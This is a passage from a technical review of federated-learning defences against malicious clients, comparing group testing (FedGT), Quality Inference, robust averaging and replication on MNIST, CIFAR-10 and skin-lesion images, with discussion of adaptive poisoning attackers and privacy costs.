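The three terms count the group tests, the retests of attackers and the retests of benign suspects. In the running case, they add up to 60 + 5 + 0.6, or about 66 tests. Larger groups would need fewer tests in total. In Aldridge's simulations with 1,000 people and a prevalence of 2.7%, placing each person in four pools of 25 took 245 tests on average, compared with 318 for Dorfman's procedure.

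Under secure aggregation, the server cannot test a suspect alone, but it can place each suspect in a new group with four participants whom the first stage cleared. If those four are benign, the new group is contaminated only if the suspect is malicious. The other four still dilute a malicious update, as in any group of five, but other suspects no longer affect the result.

The organiser has to avoid drawing all four companions from the same negative group of five, because the server could then subtract that group's sum and be left with the suspect's update minus the fifth member's. Two suspects also can't share the same four companions, because subtracting one group's sum from the other's would leave only the difference between the two suspects' updates. The privacy check therefore has to cover the groups from both stages together.

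Suppose the first stage requires two positives out of three, and tests err 5% of the time. This stage produces 11.5 benign suspects and just under five malicious ones, so each retest of all suspects adds about 16 tests. *Modified Dorfman procedure for pool tests with dilution* (2020) explains that in Dorfman's two-stage procedure, a person is a false positive only if both the pool and the individual test are positive. The error rates multiply here too, so one retest leaves 11.5 × 0.05, or about 0.6, false accusations. The first stage misses 0.04 attackers and the retest misses 5% of the rest, for a total of about 0.3.

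| Procedure | Average number of tests | False accusations | Missed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three positives required, no retest | 60 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Two positives required, no retest | 60 | 11.5 | 0.04 |
| Two positives, then one positive retest | 76 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Two positives, then two positive retests | 93 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Two positives, then two of three retests positive | 109 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

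Retesting each suspect once adds 16 tests and results in fewer false accusations and fewer missed malicious participants than the strict one-stage rule. Retesting each suspect three times reduces both errors much further, but nearly half of the 109 tests are then retests.

These figures assume that the errors in a participant's tests are independent. *Group Testing Enables Asymptomatic Screening for COVID-19 Mitigation* (2020) argues that this is too pessimistic for infected people, because a sample with plenty of virus tends to test positive every time. Requiring further positive results therefore loses fewer true cases than it would if errors were independent, while requiring two confirmatory tests instead of one would significantly reduce the false-positive rate.

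For model updates, correlated errors can also lead to false accusations against benign participants with unusual data, because a retest will probably flag them again. In the earlier example, the two-of-three rule would make suspects of nearly all five unusual participants, and an average of 4.7 would still be accused after one retest. An organiser would need other evidence to clear them.

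## Experiments with one round of group tests

The calculations so far counted accusations, but the main experiments with FedGT mostly measured how well the model performs after the server removes the accused clients. FedGT does much better by that measure than by the number of clients it classifies correctly.

### The set-up

Xhemrishi and colleagues simulated 15 clients, zero to five of them attackers, in eight groups of four. Before training, the attackers either relabelled one class as another, such as horses as deer, or moved every label up by one. They otherwise followed the protocol. The server tested the groups in only one round, removed the accused clients and continued training with the rest.

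| Dataset | Model | Training rounds | Test in round | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | single-layer network | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| ISIC2019 | EfficientNet-B0 | 40 | 5 | 3 |

ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 are standard image classifiers of modest size. The second had already learned from a large collection of everyday photographs.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, each client received an equal random share of the images, about 4,000 for MNIST and 3,300 for CIFAR-10, so benign clients had similar data. The skin images in ISIC2019 came from six imaging systems. Xhemrishi and colleagues split them by system, then repeatedly halved the largest part until there were 15 parts. This left clients 4 and 10 with very unusual data. Neither, one or both of these clients were malicious, depending on which of the three runs it was, so the averages combine quite different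 situations. With no attackers, there was only one run on the skin images.

Results from different versions of FedGT are not comparable. The first preprint appeared in May 2023. In July 2024, Xhemrishi and colleagues replaced the group test, introduced the two decision rules and ran new experiments. The results here are for the newer method.

### The rival methods

Two of the four comparisons are simple limits. With no defence, the server averages all updates. With the ideal defence, the server is given the attackers' identities and removes exactly those clients. The other two comparisons are robust averaging rules.

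RFA (robust federated aggregation) replaces the average with an approximate geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, which for a single parameter is the ordinary median. In the earlier example, where nine clients send +1 and one sends −19, the median is +1 although the average is −1. The server can approximate the geometric median by repeatedly taking weighted averages, each time giving less weight to updates far from the current estimate. Secure aggregation can compute these averages, so individual updates stay hidden.

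Multi-Krum assumes that malicious updates lie far from benign ones. It scores each update by its distances to its nearest neighbours and averages the updates with the best scores. The original method needs access to every update. A later version uses cryptography to reveal only the distances between updates, although Xhemrishi and colleagues say it is unclear whether those distances leak further information. Multi-Krum also requires the number of attackers as an input. The experiments used the true number, which a real organiser would not know.

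FedGT's test used 100 correctly labelled images and, for targeted attacks, measured recall for the class under attack. Neither rival uses such information. A better result for FedGT therefore doesn't show that grouping clients is better in itself, since part of the difference may come from the extra information.

### Targeted attacks

Attack accuracy is the share of test images from the attacked class that the model assigns to the label the attackers wanted. Lower is better for the defender. These are the average percentages of horses that the CIFAR-10 model classified as deer:

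| Attackers | No defence | RFA | FedGT-n̂m | FedGT-Δ | Ideal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 18.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

With five attackers, attack accuracy was about 40% without a defence, 25.16% with RFA, 18.32% with FedGT-n̂m and 5.32% with FedGT-Δ. Multi-Krum did very poorly whenever there was at least one attacker. This may be because relabelling one of ten classes changes only a small part of an update, so a malicious update can be close to the benign ones.

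FedGT-n̂m performs well with up to three attackers but worse with more, because it uses an estimate to set how many participants it accuses, and that estimate becomes less reliable as attackers contaminate more groups. Its results with five attackers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points over five runs.

FedGT-Δ stops the attack but lowers overall accuracy. With five attackers, accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% for no defence and 80.5% for the ideal defence. Xhemrishi and colleagues call this a slight penalty, and it may be acceptable when the attack targets a critical class, but an organiser interested only in overall accuracy would have done better with no defence.

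The attack was weak on MNIST. Even with five attackers and no defence, the model classified only 3.2% of ones as sevens. FedGT-Δ reduced this to 0.07%, RFA to 0.17% and FedGT-n̂m to 1.5%. Multi-Krum did best with three or more attackers, although its lead over FedGT-Δ was small.

The two robust averaging rules did much worse on the skin images. With five attackers, the undefended model classified 38.7% of melanomas as moles. RFA lowered this to 38.5%, and Multi-Krum did only slightly better. FedGT-n̂m reduced the figure to 22.7% and FedGT-Δ to 17.7%. FedGT-Δ's larger reduction again came with lower overall performance. Its balanced accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 60.3% without a defence and 61.4% with FedGT-n̂m.

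### Untargeted attacks

The ranking was different against attackers who shifted every label. The table shows accuracy (balanced accuracy for ISIC2019) with five attackers, in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | RFA | FedGT-n̂m | FedGT-Δ | Ideal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.4 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 76.8 | 80.9 |
| ISIC2019 | 42.6 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 50.1 | 58.9 |

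RFA outperformed both versions of FedGT on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Xhemrishi and colleagues expected this, because shifting all the labels makes malicious updates very different from benign ones when the benign clients have similar data. The geometric median then works much like a majority vote, and ten benign clients outvote five attackers. RFA does this without accusing anyone, so an organiser who fears only crude attacks and whose clients have similar data has little reason to use group tests, except to identify the attackers.

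On CIFAR-10 with four attackers, FedGT-n̂m was slightly ahead of RFA, at 80.4% to 79.8%, but with a fifth it fell to 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points over the five runs. Multi-Krum also did very well with up to four attackers and then dropped sharply, even though it was given the number of attackers. On MNIST it stayed close to the ideal defence.

On the skin images, FedGT-n̂m did better than RFA and Multi-Krum for every number of attackers except one. FedGT-Δ did worse than RFA when there were three or more attackers. In some of those runs, it removed benign clients with fairly ordinary data, leaving the model to be trained on data from the unusual clients.

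### How many clients FedGT misclassified

Xhemrishi and colleagues compared their two decision rules using the weighted error from the previous section with β = 0.5, averaged over all runs and numbers of attackers. This error is half the total number of missed attackers and false accusations, divided by the number of clients. With 15 clients, an error of 8.13% means that about 2.4 clients (2 × 0.0813 × 15) were misclassified on average. The table gives the number of misclassified clients in brackets.

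| Dataset and attack | FedGT-n̂m | FedGT-Δ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 8.13% (2.4) | 10.54% (3.2) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 8.78% (2.6) | 13.80% (4.1) |
| ISIC2019, targeted | 8.83% (2.6) | 19.83% (5.9) |
| MNIST, untargeted | 6.93% (2.1) | 8.55% (2.6) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 7.05% (2.1) | 10.33% (3.1) |
| ISIC2019, untargeted | 6.12% (1.8) | 11.50% (3.5) |

An organiser who accuses nobody would also have a low error rate, because its only mistakes would be the attackers it missed. If the average gives equal weight to runs with each number of attackers from zero to five, that organiser makes 2.5 wrong classifications per run, or 8.3%. If the average leaves out the runs with no attackers, it makes three, or 10%. Against targeted attacks, FedGT-n̂m is therefore about as accurate as accusing nobody, and FedGT-Δ is less accurate. Only FedGT-n̂m against untargeted attacks is clearly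 better than accusing nobody.

The models still improved a great deal, because missing an attacker does much more harm than excluding a benign client. When data are similar, benign clients are nearly interchangeable, so the model can lose several of them and still learn most of what it needs. A few remaining attackers can preserve much of the attack's effect. On CIFAR-10, FedGT-Δ makes more mistakes than FedGT-n̂m but protects the horse class far better. Xhemrishi and colleagues prefer FedGT-n̂m because its combined error, which weights both mistakes equally, is lower, although the model accuracy they report is often higher with FedGT-Δ.

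The combined error also doesn't separate missed attackers from false accusations, so readers can't tell from it what share of the accused were innocent. A hospital that wants to contest its removal would need that share. The quality of the final model doesn't show it either, because a procedure can remove many benign clients along with most of the attackers and still produce an accurate classifier.

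### Removing benign clients with unusual data

On the skin images, FedGT often outperformed an ideal defence that removes all the attackers and nobody else. With three attackers, the model left by the ideal defence classified 21.3% of melanomas as moles, compared with 18.7% for FedGT-n̂m and 19.1% for FedGT-Δ. In the untargeted experiments with two attackers, FedGT-n̂m reached a balanced accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 62.5% for the ideal defence.

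Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to the benign clients with unusual data, such as clients 4 and 10, which FedGT expels but the ideal defence keeps.

The effect is easiest to see in the run with no attackers, where every accusation was false:

| No attackers, ISIC2019 | Melanomas classified as moles | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.9% | 63.3% |
| FedGT-n̂m | 16.1% | 62.9% |
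| FedGT-Δ | 15.9% | 60.7% |

Both versions greatly improved the result for melanoma, although a single run is weak evidence for the exact size of the effect. The improvement is unsurprising because the test ranks groups by melanoma recall and so identifies clients who lower it. Balanced accuracy did not improve, and with FedGT-Δ it fell by 2.6 points, presumably because the expelled clients had been useful for other diagnoses.

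The gain in melanoma detection does little for the expelled hospitals. Their records may be correct but come from different patients or a different camera. The test set is a random sample of all the images, so it contains few from a small hospital, and the published accuracy barely reflects how the model performs on that hospital's patients. Malkani's experiments showed that the loss for those patients can be large.

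An organiser who only wants a better model could leave a hospital's update out of the average without calling the hospital malicious, and could ask it to check its labels. Members who agreed to a search for attackers did not necessarily agree to let the organiser select the most useful data.

### Heterogeneity in controlled steps

Real hospitals differ in many ways at once. Xhemrishi and colleagues varied one difference, how many images of each class a client holds. For each class in CIFAR-10, they drew the clients' shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of producing random shares that add up to one. The shares are more uneven when its parameter α is lower. At a low α, a few clients hold most of the horse images and others have hardly any. The experiments used α from 0.4 to 1.0 and one, three or five attackers, who again relabelled horses as deer.

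With one attacker, both versions of FedGT had lower attack accuracy than RFA and Multi-Krum. FedGT-Δ came close to the ideal defence but had the lowest overall accuracy of all the methods, so Xhemrishi and colleagues consider FedGT-n̂m the best choice here. With three or five attackers, FedGT-Δ had the lowest attack accuracy of any practical defence at every α, and they describe its effect on overall accuracy as negligible. Its false accusations are thus easier to justify when there are more attackers, because flagging many clients gains little when only one of the 15 is malicious.

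### Thirty clients

The larger experiment had 30 clients, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six. Xhemrishi and colleagues ran it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on the skin images, which they considered suited to smaller federations. Against the targeted attack, FedGT-Δ performed very close to the ideal defence on both datasets and better than RFA. It performed far better than Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and about as well on MNIST. Against the untargeted attack, all of these methods gave similar results.

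FedGT could have produced good models without finding the right six clients. As calculated above, 12 error-free tests identify exactly the right six among 30 in less than 1% of cases. Because 24 clients are benign and the clients have similar data, the model can still perform well despite many false accusations. The experiment also tests only a 20% prevalence of malicious clients, below the 27% that the layout allows for.

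### Attackers who adapt during training

Most of the experiments used labels that the attackers had corrupted before training. Xhemrishi and colleagues also tested an attack in which malicious clients choose new labels every round. Each attacker runs the current shared model on its own correctly labelled examples of the class it wants to damage. If the model classifies an example correctly, the attacker replaces the label with the class the model ranked second. If the model is wrong, the attacker uses the wrong prediction as the label, which reinforces the mistake.

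- On MNIST, Multi-Krum was generally the best defence. FedGT-Δ stayed competitive, but its overall accuracy dropped noticeably with three or more attackers.
- On CIFAR-10, both versions of FedGT beat RFA and Multi-Krum for every number of attackers. Multi-Krum did worse than no defence.
- On the skin images, both versions again beat the two rivals. FedGT-Δ even had better melanoma recall than the ideal defence, but at the cost of balanced accuracy.

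These attackers respond to the model but not to the group tests. Because the only test is in round five, a client that controls its own behaviour could train honestly until the test and start its attack in round six. The experiments also do not include a backdoor or a client that manipulates its update directly. The results are therefore strongest for data corrupted before training.

### Communication cost

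The test round takes 32 masked updates instead of 15, and the other rounds need no more communication than usual. Over the 30 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, ordinary secure aggregation takes 450 updates and FedGT at most 482, an increase of 7%. RFA needs about three times as much communication as secure aggregation in every round, equivalent to about 1,350 updates over all 30 rounds. The private version of Multi-Krum adds little traffic for the server, but the traffic for each client grows with the number of clients, and the server has to run it in every round.

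FedGT also gives up some privacy, whereas RFA does not. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, point out that FedGT's groups mix each client's update with fewer others. They require that the server see only the sum over all clients, so they conclude that FedGT is not directly applicable. Two of the paper's five authors, Graell i Amat and Östman, also worked on FedGT.

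### A later comparison

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) later repeated the untargeted attack with 15 clients, 20 training rounds and ten runs per setting. It reports F1, which measures the accusations more directly. Xhemrishi and Graell i Amat also developed FedGT, so this isn't an independent replication. The experiments applied the test in every round, and for the single-round version of FedGT the paper reports the best result from any round. Those figures are optimistic because a real organiser could not pick that round in advance.

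| Attackers | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | ISIC2019 | Accusing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The last column is a calculated benchmark: the score of an organiser who accuses all 15 clients. This organiser has perfect recall but poor precision, and would score higher than FedGT on the skin images when there are three or more attackers. With one attacker, FedGT's score on the skin images averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.49. These figures are consistent with FedGT accusing only the attacker in four of the ten runs and missing the attacker in the other six.

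If a rule accuses exactly as many clients as there are attackers, F1 equals the share of attackers it catches. An F1 of 0.27 with three attackers would mean more than four wrong classifications out of 15. The original experiments on the same dataset averaged 1.8 wrong classifications for FedGT-n̂m, although that average includes easier cases with fewer attackers. The results for similar data are much better and broadly agree with the original ones.

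Quality Inference, a simpler method that Pejo had helped develop to measure each client's contribution, did better than FedGT on uneven data using the same groups. It compares the groups in pairs and raises or lowers their members' scores according to which group performs better. In a single round, it reached an F1 of 0.57 to 0.76 on the skin images, higher than FedGT for every number of attackers. FedGT's weakness therefore comes partly from how it tests and decodes, and not only from the small number of groups. Both methods improved when they combined results from many rounds.

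## Repeating the tests over several rounds

Training usually lasts for dozens of rounds, so an organiser can repeat the group tests and combine the results. Chance errors then matter less, because a benign client will rarely be implicated by chance every time. If the groups change between rounds, repetition can also help distinguish between clients who shared a group.

### Why the groups have to change

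Suppose client 1 is the only attacker among 15 clients, and the server knows there is exactly one. In each round the server divides the clients into three groups of five and tests each group, and each test has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the first round the groups are clients 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15, and only the first group tests positive.

If the attacker is one of clients 1 to 5, all three tests were right. If it is in another group, two were wrong. The results are therefore (0.95/0.05)² = 361 times as likely in the first case, so each of these five clients gets a weight of 361 and every other client gets a weight of 1. A client's probability of being the attacker is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, which is about 20% for each of the five.

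In the next round the server multiplies the old weights by the new ones. The table compares keeping the same groups with switching to {1, 6, 7, 11, 12}, {2, 3, 8, 13, 14} and {4, 5, 9, 10, 15}. In both cases only client 1's group tests positive.

| Clients | After one round | After two rounds, same groups | After two rounds, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | 130,321 | 130,321 |
| 2 to 5 | 361 | 130,321 | 361 |
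| 6, 7, 11, 12 | 1 | 1 | 361 |
| All others | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reusing the same groups makes the server more certain that the attacker is one of clients 1 to 5, but each of them still has a 20% probability of being the attacker, even after twenty more rounds. With new groups, client 1's probability rises to 97.8% and that of clients 2 to 5 falls to 0.3% each. If the server draws new groups at random, a benign client has a 4/14 (29%) chance of joining the attacker's group in any one round, but only a 0.2% chance of doing so five times in a row.

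Repetition doesn't correct errors caused by a client's own data. If client 1 were a benign hospital whose unusual patient data made all its groups test positive, the calculation would give the same 97.8%, and every further round would strengthen the false accusation.

### Quality Inference

In cross-device training, the groups change without any special design, because the server picks a new random selection of clients for each round. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, use this to score clients. The server measures how much each round's combined update improves the model's accuracy on a test set, and then applies three rules:

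- If a round improved the model more than the round before it, every client in it gains a point.
- In that case, every client in the round before it loses a point.
- If a round made the model worse, every client in it loses a point.

Improvements normally shrink as training goes on, so a larger improvement than in the previous round suggests good data in the later round or poor data in the earlier one. Suppose accuracy changes by +4, +1, +3 and −1 percentage points over four rounds. Accuracy improved more in round 3 than in round 2, so round 3's clients gain a point and round 2's clients lose one. Round 4's clients lose a point because accuracy fell. Many of these points are undeserved, but Pejó and colleagues assume that luck affects all clients about equally over time.

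Because two of the rules deduct points, benign clients usually end up with negative scores too. A client's score is therefore informative only when compared with other clients' scores.

Pejó and colleagues tested the method over 100 rounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two types of network. Their attacker sent the exact opposite of its correct update. With five clients, two of them in each round, the attacker finished 23 to 27 points below the average benign client. With 100 clients, ten of them in each round, the gap was one to six points. The larger federation provides less evidence about each client and dilutes its effect more, because a client takes part in about ten rounds instead of about 40 and shares each round with nine others instead of one.

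Free-riders, who send an update of zero to get the model without contributing, were harder to find. In two of the four experiments with one free-rider among 100 clients, the free-rider's score was better than the benign average. Pejó and colleagues call both kinds of misbehaviour naive and do not present the method as a defence against carefully designed attacks.

### Adding up FedGT's results

In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi and colleagues extended FedGT to many rounds. The server runs the group tests and the decoder in each round, and adds up each client's log-likelihood ratios L. If a client's L is −1 in one round and −2 in the next, the total is −3, so the combined results are about 20 (e³) times as likely if the client is malicious as if it is honest.

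Adding the ratios is justified only if a client behaves the same way in every round and the test errors in different rounds are independent. If earlier rounds have exposed one member of a positive group, the other members deserve less suspicion, but the sum misses this because the decoder starts afresh each round.

Xhemrishi and colleagues describe three ways to choose the groups: keep them the same, change them according to a preset plan, or adapt them to earlier results. Keeping the same groups brought no improvement, which fits the calculation above. They used preset groups in the main experiments and left adaptive ones for future work.

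They also extended the version of Quality Inference that uses FedGT's groups. The server compares each group with the others in its round and with all the groups in the rounds just before and after, which gives 7 + 16 = 23 comparisons per group when each round has eight groups. FedGT compares only groups from the same round. When Xhemrishi and colleagues tried spreading FedGT's groups over several rounds, the results were meaningless, even after they corrected for the different rates of improvement.

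Frequent testing removes FedGT's communication advantage. Over 20 rounds with 15 clients, ordinary secure aggregation takes 300 masked updates. Testing eight groups of four in 19 of those rounds adds 608, which roughly triples the total and brings it to about RFA's level.

### What repetition achieved in experiments

Xhemrishi and colleagues compared the multi-round methods in the same experiments as single-round FedGT, with 15 clients, 20 training rounds and ten runs per setting. The server tested the groups in every round except the first. A clustering algorithm then separated suspects from other clients by their accumulated scores.

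For comparison, they also scored each client by the cosine similarity between its own model and the combined update, added up over the rounds. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. This calculation requires the individual models, which secure aggregation hides, so the server would have to do it on encrypted data to protect privacy.

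The table gives the average F1 with five attackers, with the standard deviation over the ten runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | ISIC2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-round Quality Inference | 0.98 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.22 | 0.91 ± 0.07 |
| Multi-round FedGT | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.19 | 0.61 ± 0.19 |
| Cosine similarity per client | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.57 ± 0.25 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
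| Single-round FedGT | 0.58 ± 0.14 | 0.44 ± 0.17 | 0.44 ± 0.25 |

Repetition nearly solved the problem when clients had similar data, with all three multi-round methods scoring at least 0.96 for every number of attackers. On the unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images, repetition raised FedGT's score only from 0.44 to 0.50, the score an organiser would get by accusing all 15 clients. Repetition probably helped so little because benign clients with unusual data keep making their groups look bad, however often the groups change. Quality Inference did much better, perhaps because it counts many small differences between groups, whereas FedGT reduces each group to a yes or no.

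The results for other numbers of attackers follow the same pattern, with some exceptions:

| Data | Attackers | Quality Inference | FedGT | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 3 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 7 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| ISIC2019 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ISIC2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| ISIC2019 | 7 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

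Cosine similarity performed best on the skin images with one or three attackers but poorly with seven. The method compares every client with the combined update, and seven attackers supply almost half of that update. Benign clients with uneven data also agree less with one another.

Many of these averages come from runs with widely varying results. With one attacker on uneven CIFAR-10 data, Quality Inference scored 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so it sometimes worked perfectly and sometimes failed badly. With five attackers on the same data, Quality Inference's lead over FedGT (0.84 to 0.50) is too large to be chance over ten runs. The differences between FedGT and cosine similarity on that data (0.50 and 0.57), and between Quality Inference and cosine similarity on the skin images (0.91 and 0.89), could easily be chance. All ten runs also divided the data among the clients in the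 same way, and another division might favour a different method.

F1 does not show which kind of error dominates. With five attackers among 15 clients, an organiser who accuses everyone makes ten false accusations, misses nobody and scores 0.50. An organiser who accuses three clients, two of them correctly, makes one false accusation, misses three attackers and also scores 0.50. Multi-round FedGT's 0.50 could therefore reflect many false accusations or few. The experiments always included at least one attacker. If the clustering always splits the clients into two sets, the organiser will accuse someone even when all the clients are benign.

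A low score can also come from careless labelling. In a separate experiment, Xhemrishi and colleagues gave each client a different rate of random label errors. The ranking by Quality Inference had a correlation with these rates of 0.94 on similar data, 0.79 on uneven data and 0.68 on the skin images, where 1 would be a perfect match. This helps to judge whose data improve the model, but it means the method cannot distinguish sabotage from careless labelling.

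Scores also take several rounds to become reliable. With five attackers and uneven CIFAR-10 data, Quality Inference did not exceed an F1 of 0.7 until the eleventh round. An organiser who waits that long lets the attackers influence more than half of the training.

### Attackers who misbehave only in some rounds

The attackers in *Detect & Score* corrupted their labels in every round. Attackers who know the organiser repeats the tests have other options. Apart from the experiments named below, what follows is untested reasoning.

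An attacker can alternate between attacking and behaving well, which breaks the assumption that a client is either malicious in every round or in none. In the earlier case with 5% malicious participants, random groups of five and a 5% error rate, a benign client's group tests positive with probability 21.7%, and an active attacker's with probability 95%. Each positive result therefore adds log(0.217/0.95) = −1.48 to a client's total, and each negative result adds log(0.783/0.05) = +2.75.

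Over 20 rounds, a client who always attacks reaches an average total of −25, which is overwhelming evidence of guilt. A client who attacks in 11 of the 20 rounds averages +2.6, which is evidence of innocence.

The organiser could accuse anyone whose groups test positive five times in a row, instead of using the total number of positive tests. This rule would catch 77% of attackers who are active for five consecutive rounds, and would accuse fewer than 1% of benign clients over 20 rounds. Over the same period, it would catch about two-thirds of attackers who pause every third round, but only about a quarter of those who attack every other round.

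Spreading an attack over several rounds may also make it less effective. In preliminary experiments on SAFELearning, Zhang and colleagues found that attackers who plant a backdoor this way must still magnify their updates by a minimum factor in each round. They add that a model tends to forget a backdoor planted early, so attackers have reason to wait until training is almost complete. In the main tests, the server detected most of these late attacks, but the attackers magnified their updates, which a client with shifted labels does not have to do. An organiser should at least keep testing until training ends.

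### Different updates for different groups

Group testing assumes that each client contributes the same update to all its groups and to the final model. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot verify this. In the 15-client layout, client 8 belongs to four groups. It could send a harmless update to all four and a corrupt one to the final aggregation, and no test would detect the corrupt update.

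Client 8 could also incriminate another client by corrupting only its own contribution to group 1, which contains clients 1, 2, 4 and 8. Client 8's other three groups then test negative, so COMP clears it. COMP also clears clients 2 and 4 because they belong to other groups that test negative. Client 1 belongs to no other group, so COMP accuses it.

The organiser can prevent this by making each client commit cryptographically to a single update. The commitment hides the update and prevents the client from changing it later. Each client would have to prove that all its masked contributions contain the committed update.

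Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026), in *TAPAS*, use commitments and signatures to solve a related problem. Their protocol has two servers, and clients' updates stay private as long as the servers do not collude. A client sends its masked update to one server and the short secret needed to remove the mask to the other. A malicious client could send a secret that does not fit. A malicious server could also claim that a benign client had done so. The protocol settles who is at fault as follows:

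1. Each client signs its message to each server.
2. Before the servers exchange any client data, they agree on a list of clients from whom both hold validly signed messages, and both servers sign the list.
3. If a check on a client fails later, the servers exchange the signed messages. If both signatures are valid but the messages contradict each other, the client is at fault, and its own signatures prove it.
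4. If a server reports an error but cannot produce the signed message, or if the messages turn out to be consistent, that server is at fault.

This blame phase proves that a client sent inconsistent messages or that a server raised a false alarm, but it doesn't show whether an update is poisoned. A client that trains on wrong labels but follows the protocol will pass, although TAPAS can also make clients prove that their updates stay within a size limit. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou measured computing time, not resistance to attacks on group tests. With 100 clients and updates of 262,144 numbers, a client needed 0.8 seconds, the main server 10.2 seconds and the other server 0.5 seconds. To protect FedGT, an organiser would have to extend the consistency check to every group a client joins.

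### Attackers who know the groups

FedGT's calculations assume that attackers are distributed at random, in which case three of them will rarely contaminate every group in the 15-client layout. But someone who knows the layout and can choose which clients to compromise can pick three that contaminate every group, such as clients 4, 8 and 9.

Changing the groups every round helps only if the attackers do not know the plan. Five random attackers contaminate all eight groups with probability 19%, so over 20 rounds with different preset groups, this will happen in about four rounds. If the attackers can see the plan in advance, they can choose to attack only in those rounds.

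Attackers who know the groups can also frame a particular client. In the example with three groups of five, an attacker that wants the organiser to accuse client 2 can attack only when the two are in the same group, which happens in about six of 20 rounds. In the other rounds every group is clean. If the tests make no errors, the attacker and client 2 have identical results, so no decoder can distinguish the guilty client from the innocent one.

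Two attackers can do even more damage if each attacks only when it shares a group with client 2, which is innocent. Client 2's group then tests positive in about ten of the 20 rounds, compared with only about six for each attacker's group.

The best protection is to keep the groups secret until the clients have submitted their updates, and use each set of groups only once. SAFELearning does this, and also hides the number of groups so that attackers cannot estimate how they are distributed. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test deliberate framing. Random groups offer little protection if one attacker can register under many client identities, so SAFELearning relies on a trusted party to check the identity of every client.

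### What many rounds cost in privacy

New groups improve detection, but they also give the server new sums to combine, as in the gradient disaggregation attack described earlier. With eight groups per round, two rounds could produce enough independent sums to reveal all 15 updates if the updates stayed the same between rounds.

Updates change during training, but Xhemrishi and colleagues warn in *Detect & Score* that a client's models become nearly identical from one round to the next as training converges. Their assignment matrices protect updates only within a single round, and they leave the design of matrices that are safe over several rounds as an open problem. Reusing the same groups would avoid the leak, but it did not improve detection. Leaving long gaps between test rounds should reduce the risk, but it would also provide less evidence.

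A server can also use the scores to rank hospitals or companies by the quality of their data, even when secure aggregation hides every update. Pejó and colleagues regard this as a flaw in federated learning. They suggest including all clients in every round, so that the server has no changing selections to compare, or hiding who took part in which round. Group tests undo the first protection by dividing the clients again. Hiding participation would leave the organiser unable to accuse anyone, because it could no longer connect a bad round with the clients who took part.

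## When several workers do the same computation

Clients in federated learning hold different data, so their updates differ even when every client is benign. In another common form of distributed training, the server owns the data and hands out computations to workers to save time. A typical task is to compute a gradient, a list of changes to the model's parameters, from a batch of examples. Because the server has the data, it can send the same batch to several workers. If the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, benign workers return exactly the same numbers, so any disagreement proves that at least one worker is wrong.

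### From disagreement to accusation

Suppose workers 1 and 2 receive the same batch and report 0.31 and 0.58 for one parameter. The two numbers don't show who is wrong, but the server can find out in two ways:

- It gives the batch to a third worker. If this worker also reports 0.31, and at most one of the three is malicious, worker 2 is the culprit.
- It computes the gradient itself. If the result is 0.31, worker 2 is the culprit.

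The majority vote takes three computations for every batch. The second method takes two, plus a third only when the workers disagree.

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses majority votes to protect training. To withstand up to s attackers, the server has 2s + 1 workers compute each gradient, so the benign workers always outnumber the attackers. With 15 workers and s = 2, the server forms three groups of five and gives each group a third of the batches. Every worker computes all of its group's gradients and returns their sum. The server accepts each group's majority answer and adds up the three accepted sums. Any worker whose answer differs from its group's majority has returned a wrong result.

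The final model is identical to one trained without attackers, even if the attackers collude and know the defence. But each worker does five times as much work as it would without replication. Chen and colleagues prove that a server relying only on the workers' answers cannot guarantee the exact sum with fewer than 2s + 1 copies. For example, with four copies and two attackers, two workers may report one value and two another, and the server cannot tell from the answers which pair is benign. DRACO was still several times to orders of magnitude faster in their experiments than defences based on the geometric median, which takes the server a lot of computation.

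### Replacing copies with recomputation

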